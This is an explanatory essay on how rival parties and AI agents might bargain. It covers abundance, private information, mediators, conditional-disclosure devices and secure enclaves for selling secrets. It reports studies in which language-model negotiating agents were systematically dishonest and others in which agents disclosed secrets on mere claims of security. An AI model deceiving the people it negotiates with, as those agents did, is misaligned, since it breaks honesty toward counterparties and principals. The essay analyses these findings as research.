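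Developers could try to train AI agents to be satisfied with less. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) includes statements written for this purpose, such as "I am content with enough". But this caution applies only to the agent's own resources. An agent acting for a user who wants to maximise expected value is supposed to follow that user's attitude to risk, so it could still gamble on the user's behalf.

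### Status, power and fear

Some people want to have more than their rivals, whatever the amounts. If A cares only about its share of the total, it has nothing to lose by trying to grab more, because a failed grab leaves it with half, just as an equal split would. This remains true however much the total grows.

Drexler accepts that status limits his argument but thinks abundance would still help. In his 2018 talk, he describes a future in which billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. The arithmetic supports him if status is one concern among several. If A values a doubling of its wealth relative to B's as much as a doubling of its own wealth, the failure probability needed to deter A falls from 0.87 when the total grows by half to 0.29 when it grows a thousandfold. That is a large drop, but 0.29 is still well above the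 0.08 needed to deter a party that doesn't care about status.

He calls the desire for power over other people "problematic". It is harder to satisfy with growth, because two rulers can't each rule the other, even if both become a thousand times richer.

Fear can stop two parties from sharing even when neither wants status or power. Suppose the total is about to grow a thousandfold and a grab would fail 30 per cent of the time. A does better to share unless it thinks there is more than a 24 per cent chance that B will later use its half to force A back to 0.5, in which case A does better to grab first. Making the prize larger hardly helps, because A would lose as much from a betrayal as from a failed grab. Even with a limitless prize, the threshold would rise only from 24 to 30 per cent. Finland faced this problem in its 1939 talks with Stalin.

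Drexler recognises this in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*: "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security." He answers that a neighbour's wealth is dangerous only if the neighbour can use it to attack. He expects AI to let rivals build defensive systems quickly and on a huge scale, and check that the systems are defensive. If so, B could live safely beside a much richer A. But the case for sharing then depends on growth and also on defence and inspection, which account for much of the difficulty.

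### One leap or many small steps

Drexler's argument also requires the parties to face a single decision about a huge expansion. At 3.5 per cent a year, his figure for typical world growth, a thousandfold increase takes about 200 years. A party that looks only one year ahead has just one year's growth to lose, so it would grab unless its attempt was more than 94 per cent likely to fail. A more patient party would hold back if it expected to lose the later growth as well when a grab failed. Uneven growth can also shift power between the parties before they have carried out their agreement.

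Researchers disagree about how sudden the growth would be. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that a large population of superhuman AI agents could develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, quotes her in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) but questions whether automating AI research would transform the physical world that quickly.

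The bargain depends on how much growth the leaders expect. A government that expects the total to grow by half will act on the 0.59 threshold, even if a thousandfold increase is coming. Drexler said in 2018 that serious policy discussion had no room for such possibilities. He proposed that experts from rival countries draft agreements informally, so that governments could turn to them once events had changed their minds. He thought that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would then look absurd.

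### Trade between moral views

Abundance may give people plenty for themselves but leave them disagreeing about how to use the rest. This disagreement can help them reach a deal, because people who want different things can trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a large group with ordinary moral views and a smaller group of total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other galaxies within reach, each gets nearly everything it wants.

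Sometimes both sides can use the same resources. Suppose one group values only bliss and another mainly wisdom. If they divide 100 worlds equally, each gets 50 worlds of the kind it wants. But if they fill all 100 with people who are both blissful and wise, and each group thinks such a world is 90 per cent as good as its ideal, each gets the equivalent of 90 ideal worlds. A minority can also bargain for something the majority barely cares about. If most people are indifferent to the welfare of digital minds and improving it takes few resources, those who do care could secure large improvements by giving up little in return.

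The idea predates the current interest in AI negotiators. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* applied it to power struggles between groups with different values, such as deep ecologists and animal welfarists, and suggested encouraging compromise through moral tolerance, democracy and global governance.

People with similar values may find it harder to trade. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie can probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship will satisfy both Annie and Bob. MacAskill and Moorhouse are especially doubtful about trade between groups that value resources linearly and have very particular ideas about their use, because each group would gain little from a compromise beyond what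 it could get by keeping its own resources.

The best time for these trades may be before anyone becomes enormously rich. People whose personal wants are still unmet might settle for enough to meet them and leave distant galaxies to others. Once they have everything they need, they may want the galaxies too. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly imagine the parties bargaining before widespread space settlement, exchanging claims on resources nobody has reached yet. A promise about another galaxy is worth little unless it binds whoever gets there, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make such binding contracts possible.

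The same bargaining could reward threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he pays her. In a footnote to the version of the essay in Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that carrying out threats uses up 1 per cent of all resources. If harms and benefits count equally, this lowers the value of the future by at most 2 percentage points. If harms count 100 times as much, the harm outweighs all the good that the other 99 per cent can do.

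## Can rivals reveal private information without being exploited?

People who want different things can trade well only if each learns what the other wants, but bargainers often have good reason to hide it. A buyer who admits how badly they need a house will probably pay more, and a government that opens its army to inspection may show an enemy where to strike. One proposed remedy is for both sides to confide in a neutral AI system, but a 1983 theorem about buyers and sellers with private valuations implies limits on what any such system can achieve. Rivals can get past these limits if they can prove what they know and if each can make its proof conditional on how the other will use it.

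### Why honest answers cost money

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that when a buyer and a seller keep their valuations of an item private, no rules can guarantee every worthwhile sale unless they bring in outside money or force people to participate. The proof assumes that the two valuations are independent, that each could lie anywhere within some range, that the ranges overlap, and that both people care only about their average gain.

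The result covers haggling, sealed bids and AI agents that exchange a million messages. Myerson and Satterthwaite dealt with all of them at once using an argument called the *revelation principle*. Instead of having people play a bargaining game, a coordinator could ask each person privately for their value, work out what they would have done in the game's equilibrium, and carry out the result. If someone could gain by lying to the coordinator, they could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, and the original strategies wouldn't have been an equilibrium. A coordinator who receives honest answers can therefore match the equilibrium result of any bargaining game, so Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to show that no such coordinator can guarantee every worthwhile trade.

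Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The coordinator can get honest answers by arranging a trade whenever the buyer's stated value is higher, charging the buyer the seller's stated value, and paying the seller the buyer's. If the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.8, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.8. Neither can get a better price by lying, because each person's price depends only on the other's answer. But the coordinator has to cover the 0.5 difference, because the trade creates a gain of 0.5 and both people receive that full amount. Counting cases with no trade as zero, the coordinator loses an average of 1/6.

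A cleverer payment rule can't reduce this loss. A buyer can always answer as a slightly less keen buyer would, and get the item just as often and at the same price as that buyer, while valuing it slightly more. To keep the keener buyer honest, the rules must leave them at least this much better off than the less keen one. If every worthwhile trade happens, a buyer with value *v* gets the item with probability *v*, and these small advantages add up to *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. Sellers need another 1/6 for the same reason, so the buyer and seller must together gain an average of 1/3 to stay honest, but trade produces only 1/6.

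Without a subsidy, even the best rules must exclude every trade in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by less than 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64, about 84 per cent of the possible 1/6. About 44 per cent of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the trades with the smallest gains.

A simple game achieves this result. Both people write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the price halfway between the two. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of their value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two-thirds of theirs plus 1/12. If the item is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and miss out on a gain of 0.2. Even brilliant AI negotiators couldn't do better on average than two people playing this game, as long as each side can still misstate its value.

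The loss is larger for some other spreads of values. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best rules always capture at least half the possible gains, though in some cases barely more than half. That guarantee is fairly reassuring for buying and selling, but it doesn't carry over directly to war, where one side's secret strength also changes what fighting is worth to the other.

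The theorem also has exceptions. Suppose the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with each value equally likely. Trade is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and a fixed price of 2 ensures they trade whenever that happens. But Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that no rules will work perfectly once every value in between has even a small chance.

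### Mediators who hear both sides

An AI mediator that can't check what people tell it has the same problem as the coordinator. Forethought proposes a mediator that never leaks secrets, but the buyer's answer would still affect the terms. Suppose the mediator sets the price halfway between the two reported values, and the seller is honest. A buyer with a value of 0.8 then has a reason to lie, because they expect to gain 0.21 by claiming a value of 0.53 and only 0.16 by telling the truth.

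Forethought conceded in 2026 that designers could rule out such lies only by giving up many good deals. One of its hopes is that people will struggle to recognise when lying would benefit them, but this may not last if each party has an AI agent looking for those opportunities. Forethought also acknowledges that nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes negotiations would need, and suggests starting with small matters, such as where to set the office thermostat.

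The mediator's owner may cause a further loss. Myerson and Satterthwaite also considered a profit-maximizing broker who controls all trade between the buyer and the seller. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the broker arranges a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. These trades produce only half the possible gains, and the broker keeps half of those. A company with a monopoly on trusted AI mediation would have the same incentive to restrict trade.

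A mediator may get franker answers after the parties have agreed on a price. The negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed mediation at this stage in 1985 and called it *post-settlement settlement*. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested it on 344 people who bargained in pairs over a web domain. In one group, a language model interviewed each side privately after the pair had made a deal, then proposed a replacement that took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted 87 per cent of the time. People in this group rated their final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who kept their original deals.

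The model rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that the pairs had overlooked or avoided discussing. Yang and Nyarko give the example of a buyer who needs the domain for an imminent product launch. While they are negotiating the price, the buyer hides the deadline because the seller could use it to demand more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can mention the deadline safely, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too. Yang and Nyarko also cite a study of procurement auctions in which suppliers knew which location the buyer preferred. Only 42 per cent of suppliers recommended that location when asked before the auction, but 94 per cent of winning suppliers recommended it afterwards.

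This method improves existing deals, so it can't help when a sale fails because the buyer and seller bluffed about the price. The experiment was also less adversarial than a real rivalry, because the instructions told participants they weren't competing with each other for the bonus. Rivals might also bargain differently in the first round if they expected a second.

### When silence gives the answer away

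If people can prove what they know, hiding it becomes harder. Suppose equal numbers of used cars are worth $2,000, $4,000, $6,000 and $8,000. Only the seller knows what a car is worth, but any seller can show a mechanic's report for free. If nobody shows one, buyers will pay the average, $5,000. Sellers of $8,000 and $6,000 cars then do better by showing their reports. The cars without reports are now worth $3,000 on average, so sellers of $4,000 cars show theirs too. Buyers can then conclude that any car without a report is worth $2,000.

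Economists call this process *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981. Nobody has to force the sellers to disclose anything, and the reports are honest because a mechanic wrote them. But the argument works only if buyers know that every seller could get a report. If some sellers can't, a seller without a report may still have a good car, and sellers of bad cars can claim that they couldn't get one either. A high fee would also give some sellers an excuse for not having a report.

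Unravelling can also fail because the truth would help the other side drive a harder bargain. If a buyer proves that a house is worth $500,000 to them, the seller may charge $500,000. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses bargains of this kind, in which a party that learns the truth sets terms that leave the other no better off than with no deal. The party with the private information therefore does not want to disclose all of it.

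Experiments with AI agents partly support this worry. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had five models from 2025 haggle over prices in 15,000 negotiations. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash made the fastest concessions and kept only 24.3 per cent of the available gain, compared with 47.2 per cent for the best buyer, o3. It also closed the fewest deals. Bergemann and colleagues think its quick concessions revealed how much it was willing to pay. But an agent that tries to profit from private information may still fail. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), language-model agents with private information were systematically dishonest, but their dishonesty did not get them better terms.

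### Showing strength without showing where to strike

Sometimes a rival would gladly prove one fact but can't without exposing another. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, work through the case of the two countries and the inspectors. Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 1. A makes a single offer, and if B refuses, they fight, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting, whoever wins. B wins with probability 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. B knows which, but A thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that it is strong.

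A strong B expects 0.5 from war, and a weak B expects 0.2. If A offers 0.5, B accepts either way and A keeps 0.5. If A offers 0.2, a weak B accepts but a strong B fights, and A's average payoff is 0.65. A therefore offers 0.2, which leads to war if B is strong.

B could invite inspectors to confirm its strength. A would then offer 0.5, and a strong B would be no worse off than if it had fought. If the inspectors could learn nothing else, the used-car argument would apply, and A would take B's refusal to admit them as a sign of weakness.

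But B also has a weak point at one of two sites. In a surprise attack on the weak site, A would gain 0.1 and B would lose 0.2, while A would lose 0.15 by attacking the other site. If A has to guess, it would lose 0.025 on average by attacking, so it attacks neither. Inspectors who examine B's army would also discover which site is weak. A would then offer 0.5 and attack anyway, leaving B with 0.3, so a strong B does better to keep the inspectors out and fight.

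An inspection that confirmed B's strength and revealed nothing else would solve the problem, but it may be hard to prove that strength without revealing information that others could exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that an AI agent might have to share its entire neural network to prove one thing about itself, exposing such information. They also describe a village whose warriors are camped on a mountain, with tougher warriors camping higher up. The villagers gladly reveal the camp's location if it is high, but keep quiet if it is low, because revealing it would bring enemy paratroopers close to their homes. Some fighting therefore still happens, even though the villagers can choose exactly how much to disclose.

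### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose letting B disclose its secrets only to an opponent that has already given up the ability to misuse them. They model this as a four-step *commitment game*, in which players choose devices that act for them.

1. Each player learns its own private information.
2. All the players submit their devices at the same moment. Each device contains a rule for disclosure and a rule for action, and both can depend on the other players' devices.
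3. The devices disclose information according to their rules. A device can withhold the truth but can't fake it.
4. The devices act, using whatever they have learned, and their owners can't overrule them. They can also use a shared random signal, for instance to draw lots.

Suppose the two countries plan that A will offer 0.55 to a strong B and 0.25 to a weak one, B will accept, and A will leave the weak point alone. B's device admits the inspectors only if A's device will follow this plan. A's device makes the planned offer only if B's device discloses the truth and accepts. Everyone then does better than before.

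| | Without devices | With devices |
|---|---|---|
| Strong B | 0.50 (war) | 0.55 |
| Weak B | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| A, on average | 0.65 | 0.66 |

A *folk theorem* shows that players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in equilibrium under stated conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved one for these games. The players can sustain a plan in equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and *interim individually rational*. "Interim" means the point when a player knows its own secret but not the others'. At that point, the player must expect at least as much from the plan as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. This must be true whatever the player's secret is, because the others may have to punish it without knowing the secret.

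To prove that such a plan works, suppose every player submits the device that the plan calls for. The devices recognise one another, disclose everything and carry out the plan. If one player submits a different device, the others still disclose everything to one another, but they disclose nothing to that player's device and carry out the harshest punishment available. Since the plan gives the player at least as much as it could get under this punishment, it gains nothing by switching devices. The same reasoning applies to every player, so the plan is an equilibrium.

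Conversely, if a plan gave a player less than it could guarantee itself under any punishment, the player would instead submit a device that ignored the plan and secured the higher payoff.

Players must be able to keep secrets from a player they are punishing. In an earlier design by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes, devices disclosed their information unconditionally, so a player that tried to punish a cheat had already revealed its own weaknesses to the cheat. That design can sustain fewer plans. In the two-country case, conditional disclosure lets B refuse A's inspectors and still threaten war, so A never learns where to strike.

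The result also removes the need for a plan to be *incentive compatible*, meaning that nobody gains by claiming to have a different secret. This requirement causes much of the difficulty in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. An earlier folk theorem by Françoise Forges (2013) still needed it because its players could make conditional commitments but couldn't prove anything about their secrets. The plan for A and B isn't incentive compatible, since a weak B would get 0.55 instead of 0.25 by claiming to be strong. But DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices prevent a weak B from making that claim. It can only disclose the truth or refuse, and A's device punishes refusal.

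### The buyer and seller again

Suppose the buyer and seller can prove their values. Each submits a device that discloses its owner's value only if the other device will do the same. The devices then trade halfway between the two values whenever the buyer's is higher. If either refuses, there is no sale. If the seller's value is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.6, they trade at 0.5 and gain 0.1 each, whereas they gained nothing with sealed envelopes. Every worthwhile trade takes place, so the average gain rises from 9/64 to 1/6, the maximum possible. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, who assumed that people could misreport their values.

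Buyers with values above about 0.85 expect to gain less with the devices than in the envelope game, because the keenest buyers profit most from hiding how keen they are. A buyer with a value of 1, for example, expects to gain 0.25 with the devices and 0.28 with envelopes. These buyers accept the devices only because the alternative is no sale. They might insist on envelopes if they could, but that would suggest to the seller that they were keen.

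### What the devices would have to do

The buyer and seller example assumes that people can prove how much they value something. This is often harder than proving how many tanks they have, since an inspector can count tanks. A homeowner has no comparable way to prove that they would rather keep their house than accept $400,000 for it. A company can open its accounts to show what a part costs to make, but the accounts won't show how desperately it needs the order.

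Showing an AI agent's instructions doesn't prove that the information in them is true. In Bergemann and colleagues' experiment, each agent's instructions contained the highest price it could pay or the lowest it could accept, and an agent could show them as proof of its limit. But a buyer who expected this could tell their agent that the limit was $600 when they would really pay $800. The agent could then disclose its instructions honestly and still give a false limit. Conditional disclosure is therefore likely to work best for physical facts, or for facts about the AI system itself, such as which commitments it will carry out.

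Even those commitments are hard to check. B must be sure that the device it examines is the one that will control A's behaviour. Suppose A's device might be a fake, and that A would then use the inspection to attack. In the worked example, a strong B gets 0.55 if the device is genuine, 0.3 if it is fake and 0.5 if B refuses the inspection. B should disclose only if the chance of a fake is at most 20 per cent. If B would lose five times the value of the territory in an attack on its weak point, the chance must be below about 1 per cent. A device good enough for a border dispute may be far too risky for a country's nuclear forces.

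DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a modern AI system's commitments may be buried in a neural network's parameters, where another developer's agent might not be able to read them. Showing the whole network could also reveal the private information that the device was supposed to protect. They suggest keeping the code for an agent's strategy separate from its private information. They also suggest letting copies of the agents examine each other inside a secure box, which deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything that the other agent's device has withheld. The devices in their main theorem cooperate only with devices that exactly match those specified in advance, though programs that read or simulate each other could relax this requirement.

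The rivals still have to bargain over which plan to use. In the two-country example, a strong B would rather accept any share above 0.5 than fight, and A would rather give a strong B any share below 0.7 than fight. The folk theorem allows many plans in this range but provides no way to choose between them. If A's device accepts only a plan that gives a strong B 0.52, and B's device accepts only one that gives it 0.65, the countries fight. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that rivals would need to coordinate on a plan beforehand or build devices flexible enough to accept several.

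A might also prefer that nobody had such devices. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version of the example, A gives B a share equal to B's chance of winning, which is 0.6 if B is strong and 0.3 if B is weak. This plan prevents war, and it can be an equilibrium because A does better than it would under B's harshest punishment. But A's average payoff is 0.61, less than the 0.65 it gets by making a low offer and risking war. A government in A's position would have reason to resist the technology unless the rivals first agreed on a plan that gave that government a larger share.

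## Can a secret be shown to a buyer and then forgotten?

Private information can spoil a deal over land, goods or weapons, and it can also be the thing for sale. A buyer won't pay for an inventor's new manufacturing process without seeing it, but after seeing it, the buyer no longer needs to pay. One proposed solution is to let AI agents examine the secret and negotiate a price inside a sealed part of a computer, which erases everything if they can't agree.

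### Why secrets are hard to sell

A buyer can't tell what information is worth until they have it, but by then the buyer "has in effect acquired it without cost". In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow called this a fundamental paradox.

Arrow noted that buyers might instead pay the average value of similar information in the past. That can drive good inventions off the market. Suppose half the inventions are worth $800,000 and the rest are worthless. Buyers will then pay up to $400,000 for an invention they haven't seen, and an inventor who could make $320,000 from a good one without selling it will sell. If three-quarters are worthless, buyers will pay only $200,000, so the good inventors will keep their work to themselves. Buyers who realise this will pay nothing, because only worthless inventions are left for sale.

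The law protects inventors only partly. Arrow thought that no legal protection could turn information fully into property, because using it reveals some of it and employees carry it to other firms. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) works only if the inventor notices the misuse, proves it and can afford to sue. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine chronometer let sailors work out their longitude. By the paper's account, Harrison showed it to officials and then waited forty years for the full reward. The paper also cites a study of 1,600 start-ups, which found that many partnerships with investors never form because entrepreneurs fear imitation.

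### A negotiation that leaves no trace

A *secure enclave* is an isolated part of a computer designed to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so someone who controls the rest of the machine should see only scrambled data. When a program starts in the enclave, the hardware records a digital fingerprint of it. The hardware can then issue an *attestation*, a signed statement that the program with that fingerprint is running in a secure enclave. An inventor can read the program's code beforehand, check that the fingerprint matches it, and only then send in the secret. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites tests in which this protection slowed Nvidia's AI chips by no more than 7 per cent, so running a language model inside an enclave is practical.

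Stephenson and colleagues propose using an enclave as a kind of automatic NDA, in four steps.

1. The inventor and the buyer each decide whether to send an AI agent. If either refuses, there is no negotiation.
2. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives its agent the details of the invention.
3. Inside the enclave, the inventor's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they bargain over the price.
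4. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor together. If either agent walks away or time runs out, the enclave deletes the whole session.

Suppose the invention is worth 0.8 to the buyer, and the inventor could get 40 per cent of that, or 0.32, by developing it alone. Without protection, the buyer could use whatever the inventor revealed and not pay for it. The inventor therefore reveals nothing and gets 0.32, while the buyer gets nothing.

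With the enclave, a sale creates a surplus of 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48. Under the model's assumption that the agents split this equally, each side gains 0.24, so the sale is a Pareto improvement. The price is the 0.32 the inventor could realise alone plus that gain, or 0.56. More generally, if the inventor could realise a fraction α of the value alone, the price is (1 + α)/2 of the value, which is 70 per cent here.

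The enclave prevents theft but not bluffing. The model assumes that both sides know the 40 per cent figure. If the inventor could persuade the buyer's agent that it was 60 per cent, the price would rise to 0.64. The enclave also does not prevent resale. As Arrow pointed out, anyone who buys information can copy it at little or no cost, so the inventor may still need a patent or a contract after the sale.

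Cryptography offers another way to show part of a secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But Stephenson and colleagues argue that buyers often don't know which statements to ask about. A buyer who wants a forklift might receive proof that the item for sale can lift 10,000 pounds and uses very little petrol, when the item is actually an elephant. An agent that saw the whole item would notice. A single fact can also be the most valuable part of a secret. During the Second World War, proof that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes even if it had revealed nothing about the method.

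### How valuable a secret can enclaves protect?

The companies that run the enclaves might steal the secret. To make this harder, the inventor can encrypt it and split the decryption key among several companies, so that any *k* of them can recover the secret together but fewer than *k* learn nothing about it.

Let *V* be the value of the secret, *p* the chance of catching any one dishonest company, and *C* the penalty that each pays if the theft comes to light. If the chances are independent, all *k* companies escape with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Each company gains *V*/*k* if they escape and loses *C* if they don't. They expect no gain from stealing as long as

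(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> × *V*/*k* ≤ [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>] × *C*.

Multiplying both sides by *k* and dividing by (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> gives the most valuable secret that the arrangement can protect:

*V* ≤ *k*[1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>]*C* / (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

The same reasoning determines how much inspection an arms agreement needs, with *V*/*k* as the temptation to cheat and *C* as the penalty.

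Suppose *k* = 3, *p* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.02. All three companies escape with probability 0.125, so the limit is 3 × 0.875 × 0.02 / 0.125 = 0.42. If the secret is worth exactly this much, each company has a one-in-eight chance of gaining 0.14 and a seven-in-eight chance of losing 0.02. The expected gain and expected loss are both 0.0175.

The inventor therefore can't safely show the whole invention, which is worth 0.8. If the inventor shows a part worth 0.42, the buyer pays 70 per cent of that, or 0.294. The inventor develops the rest alone for another 0.152, making 0.446 in total. That is better than 0.32 without the enclave but worse than 0.56 with a perfectly secure one, and the buyer's gain falls from 0.24 to 0.126. This assumes that part of the invention is useful by itself, but some parts, such as half of a chemical formula, may be worth nothing.

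If thieves needed a fourth company's help, the limit would rise to 1.2, enough to cover the whole invention. But a 50 per cent chance of catching each company is optimistic. In a rough estimate for real cloud companies, Stephenson and colleagues put the chance of detecting a single breach at only 0.5 per cent. They assume that larger conspiracies are disproportionately easy to catch and that exposure would cost each company about $7.5 billion in lost business. On those assumptions, if any three of five companies could recover the secret, the limit would be about $1 billion. It would fall to about $340 million if larger conspiracies were not disproportionately easy to catch.

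Either figure would cover most inventions, but they aren't much help in judging secrets that a government wants, because a government doesn't lose cloud customers when it steals and may be able to order several companies to help.

### What recent attacks imply

The calculation also assumes that breaking into one enclave doesn't help with the others. Recent attacks on the hardware cast doubt on this. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone who controls a server's software and has brief physical access to it can undermine current Intel and AMD enclaves with about $160 of parts. On Intel's hardware, the attacker can also make an untrustworthy program pass attestation as a trusted one. *Mior* (2026) describes a way to forge attestations on AMD's hardware using software alone.

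Other attacks leave the attestation intact. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that the operator of a machine could work out what users were typing to a language model inside an Intel enclave, without reading the encrypted memory. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could redirect a connection so that the user checks a genuine enclave but sends data to a different, compromised machine.

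Manufacturers may not fix all of these weaknesses. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a response to an earlier physical attack, states that AMD plans no fix because its enclaves are not meant to withstand such attacks.

Dividing a secret among three companies therefore adds little protection if all three use chips with the same flaw. A neutral site is also much safer than the buyer's own, because a buyer who hosts the enclave has all the physical access an attacker needs. Stephenson and colleagues recommend adding proof that the machine is in a cloud provider's data centre.

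An ordinary inventor could still accept a lot of risk. If a successful sale brings 0.56 and theft would leave the inventor with nothing, using the enclave is better than working alone for 0.32 as long as the chance of theft is below about 43 per cent. Enclaves already look useful for many commercial secrets. But a country that could expose a military weak point can accept far less risk, as in the earlier example of the fake device. Rivals should therefore be much more careful about using enclaves to inspect each other's weapons or enforce agreements between great powers.

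### Agents that pay the wrong price

Even in a perfect enclave, the buyer's agent might misjudge the invention and pay too much. Stephenson and colleagues propose a budget cap to limit the damage. In the example, the invention is worth 0.8 and the right price is 0.56. If the agent mistakenly pays 0.86, the buyer loses 0.06. A cap of 0.7 would limit the payment to that amount, so the buyer would still gain 0.1.

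In the paper's example, an invention can be worth anything from 0 to 1, and the inventor is due 60 per cent of its value. The agent's error is equally likely to be anything between −*E* and *E*. Without a cap on the price, the buyer loses money on average once *E* is more than 0.4. Capping the price at 0.6, the right price for the most valuable invention, raises that threshold to 0.6.

Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the scheme preserves most of the gains even when agents make large mistakes. That seems too optimistic. In their model, the inventor's agent rejects any offer below the agreed share, and the buyer's agent offers too little half the time, so half of the deals fail however small the errors are. The inventor's agent could accept a slightly lower offer of 0.46, say, which is still well above the 0.32 the inventor could make alone. But buyers would then have a reason to make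 their agents underpay on purpose.

### Agents that keep the secret anyway

The scheme also fails if the inventor's agent won't show the invention. A language model can't tell directly whether it is running in an enclave or on an ordinary server, because it has only the text it receives. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how ten models responded to different kinds of evidence. Each model acted for an inventor, and a buyer's agent asked it for the full technical details. The researchers ran every combination of the ten models, ten inventions and four sets of evidence five times, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much of the secret each reply gave away, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

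| What the agent was told | Mean disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It is in an enclave | 0.445 |
| It is in an enclave, and attestation passes | 0.468 |
| It is in an enclave, and attestation fails | 0.091 |

Claiming that the agent was in an enclave raised disclosure by almost half, though anyone could type that claim. A passing attestation, which should be far better evidence, added very little on average, but its effect varied widely between models. When the attestation passed, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.75 to 0.22. GPT-4o disclosed nothing in at least half of those runs.

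All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation than after the bare claim. This is reassuring for inventors, but GPT-5.2 still scored 0.44, which would be a serious leak.

The experiment was a simulation in which no agent ran in an enclave and the researchers made up the attestation results, partly because a real enclave would have hidden the replies they wanted to score. Disclosure is also an imperfect measure of trust, since an agent might hold back details to get a better price. And the agent may not need to judge the evidence, because the inventor could have ordinary software check the attestation before sending in the secret, and then tell the agent to disclose everything. Bottazzi and Park instead told their agents to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak.

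Before this experiment, Bottazzi and Park had tried protected talks in Diplomacy, a board game in which players form alliances and secretly plan their moves. They expected language models to cooperate more if the game deleted failed negotiations, because a player could propose a plan without the risk of exposing it. Instead, the models formed fewer and weaker alliances than in ordinary talks, exchanged fewer messages, and played more selfishly.

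Bottazzi and Park suspect that the agents didn't recognise that the talks were safe. Players may instead use failed negotiations to learn whom they can trust, and deleting the talks removes this information. The trial doesn't show which explanation is right, but the second problem would be harder to fix with better attestation.

### When it pays to forget

Forgetting can be useful even when nobody is selling a secret. Game theorists usually assume *perfect recall*, which means that players never forget what they have seen or done. Schlegel and Sun drop this assumption. They imagine a pill that makes a player forget chosen information, and the other players can watch the player take it. With such a pill, two generals could inspect each other's armies, negotiate a settlement and then forget what they had seen, so that neither could use it to plan an attack. People can't do this, but an AI agent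 in an enclave could, provided nobody had kept a hidden copy.

Forgetting can also take the place of a promise. In one of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a shop can sell the same customer one item on each of two days. The customer values the item equally on both days, at anything from 0 to 1, but the shop doesn't know the value. If the customer buys on the first day, the shop learns that they are keen and raises the price. Customers expect this, so some wait.

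In equilibrium, the shop charges 0.3 on the first day. On the second, it charges 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 if they didn't. Customers who value the item at more than 0.6 buy on both days and pay 0.9 in total. Those with values between 0.3 and 0.6 buy only on the second day, for 0.3. The shop's average revenue is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45.

If the shop reliably forgets each customer overnight, customers have no reason to wait. It charges 0.5 on both days, half of the customers buy twice, and its average revenue rises to 0.5. A binding promise to keep the price at 0.5 would have the same effect. The shop can't be trusted to keep an ordinary promise, because it would gain by raising the price for customers it knew to be keen, but it can't single them out once it has forgotten who they are.

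But the customers' average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, a loss of 0.075, while the shop gains only 0.05. Forgetting therefore reduces the total value of trade and is not a Pareto improvement. Every customer who would have bought from the shop would be better off if it remembered them.

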